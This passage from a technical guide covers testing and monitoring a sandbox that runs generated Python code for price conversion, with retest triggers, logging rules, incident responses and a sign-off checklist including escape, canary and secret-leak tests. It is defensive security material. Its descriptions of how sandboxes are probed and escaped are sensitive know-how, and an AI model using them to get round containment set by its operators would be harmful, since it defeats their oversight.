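A fuzzer can also test the wrong part of a program. The V8 JavaScript engine uses a heap sandbox to separate memory that hostile code may corrupt from trusted memory. Most fuzzers test how the engine handles programs, not what happens after an attacker takes over the sandboxed memory. *Empirical Security Analysis of Software-based Fault Isolation through Controlled Fault Injection* (Bars, Schloegel and Bernhard, 2025) describes a tool that simulates such an attacker by altering values from the sandbox just as trusted code reads them. The tool found 19 security bugs. The shop can test its host in a similar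 way by replacing the worker with a program that sends malformed results.

An audit can find bugs that only an unusual sequence of events would trigger. *Systematically finding bugs in Python C extensions (575+ confirmed so far)* describes an audit in which 13 specialized AI agents read about 950,000 lines of C and C++ in 43 extension packages. They found about 560 bugs that needed fixing, though 10 to 15 percent of the findings were false alarms even after review. The number of bugs is a strong argument against allowing such packages inside an interpreter. But auditors can share the programmer's mistaken assumptions. Pydantic, for example, documented what Monty's unsafe code depended on but overlooked the garbage collector.

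Bounties attract people who don't share those assumptions, but participants concentrate on what earns money. In round 2 of Hack Monty, Pydantic paid nothing for crashes or unlimited use of memory and processor time, so the clean result is little evidence about Monty's resource limits. The 2026 Pwn2Own contest in Berlin excluded attacks that needed a coding agent's unsafe or permission-less mode, so its results don't cover agents run in such a mode.

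How much a test without an escape shows depends on the effort behind it. If a million random programs run without an escape, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in a million such programs would escape (three divided by the number of trials). But attackers don't choose programs at random. A program that escapes every time may never appear in the sample, even though a skilled person might find it in a week. If experts review the sandbox for two weeks and find nothing, that is some evidence that an attacker with two weeks would fail, but much weaker evidence that an attacker with a year would.

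### When to test again

| Change | What could go wrong | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New Python version | New syntax or attributes bypass the check, or a new bug crashes the interpreter | All |
| Newly permitted name | The object leads to other objects | Escape tests that start from the new object |
| New host function | It lends the host's rights to the code | File, secret and network tests through its arguments |
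| Updated dependency, container software or kernel | A default changes or an old bug returns | All denial and advisory tests |

Even a thoroughly tested interpreter needs new tests after an upgrade. Daniel reports in *Feedback on the recent fusil fuzzing campaign of CPython* that the fuzzer fusil repeatedly stopped finding new crashes until CPython gained a new feature. One reply in the thread mentions a bug introduced in Python 3.14 that could crash the interpreter when an object's `__iter__` method raised an exception.

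A short check can show whether the syntax that `load` permits has changed:

```python
shape = {node.__name__: node._fields for node in SYNTAX}
if shape != APPROVED_SHAPE:
    raise RuntimeError('Python changed a permitted syntax node')
```

This would have flagged positional-only parameters in Python 3.8, which later helped code bypass RestrictedPython's guards. It can't detect new attributes on existing objects.

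Settings also change. In May 2026, Willison listed `max_duration_secs` among Monty's limits, but the current setting for a single call is `max_feed_duration_secs`. A configuration file can contain a setting that no longer does anything, so the tests should trigger each limit. The tester should also record which version of the isolation software is running. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that one product, arrakis, had not updated its isolation software for at least 471 days.

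### What to log and when to stop

For every job, the host should log the source and its hash, the versions in use, the boundary the code actually ran inside, the number of rows in and out, the time and memory used, and why the job ended. If the code can call host functions, the host should also log each call and its duration, which Pydantic records in its hosted service. The host should write the log outside the sandbox and leave out passwords and suppliers' prices. Aident's *How to Test AI Agent Sandbox Network Isolation* adds two sensible tests, which check whether the log remains after the sandbox is gone and whether revoking a connection blocks the next call.

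| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The approved boundary is missing or has different settings | Stop the runner |
| Someone or something uses a canary | Stop the runner and replace the host's real passwords |
| The interpreter crashes with a memory error | Stop the runner, keep the source and investigate a possible attack |
| The code tries to read a dunder attribute | Refuse it, and hold the job for review if the next attempt does the same |
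| A job exceeds a time or memory limit | Stop the job, and stop the runner if unrelated jobs start failing too |
| A result fails `check_row` | Discard the whole result and save nothing |

A crash deserves more suspicion than an endless loop, because `map_row` uses so few operations that an honest version should never crash the interpreter.

### The checklist for `map_row`

The runner is ready when it passes every item. The example's `map_row` would fail on price formats, so the shop would have to correct the function before sign-off.

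| Item | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Normal work | A known list of 100,000 rows gives the expected output within 30 seconds | A wrong or missing row, or a longer run |
| Price formats | "1.250 EUR" gives 125,000 cents, and the held-out rows match | Any mismatch |
| File | The probe reads the canary file on the host but not in the container | The container can read it |
| Secret | The fake password appears in no result, message or log | It appears anywhere |
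| Network | The test server receives nothing from the container | Any connection |
| Processes | A test that starts 40 processes never gets past 32 | More than 32 run |
| Other rows | One customer's job finds no marker from another's | It finds one |
| Time | After an endless loop, the container is gone within 35 seconds | The container is still running |
| Memory | A test that fills 1 GB ends, and other jobs continue | The test finishes, or another job fails |
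| Printed text | The host stops an endless stream at its byte limit | The host's memory keeps growing |
| Order of checks | The runner refuses bad source before executing any of it | The conversion error appears |
| Escapes | Every escape test gives the result in its table | Any other result |
| Past advisories | Every test and variant fails to reach its target | One succeeds, or a known flaw has no repair |
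| Missing boundary | With Docker stopped, the job waits and no generated code runs | The code runs anywhere else |
| Lost boundary | If Docker stops mid-job, the database stays unchanged | Some of the new prices are in the database |
| Bad results | `check_row` refuses a missing field, a wrong type and an excessive price | It accepts one of them |
| Changed source | The runner refuses the approved function after a one-character change | It runs the changed version |
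| Log | The full record remains after Docker removes the container | Any required entry is missing |
| Stop switch | After an operator stops the runner, no further batch starts | Another batch starts |
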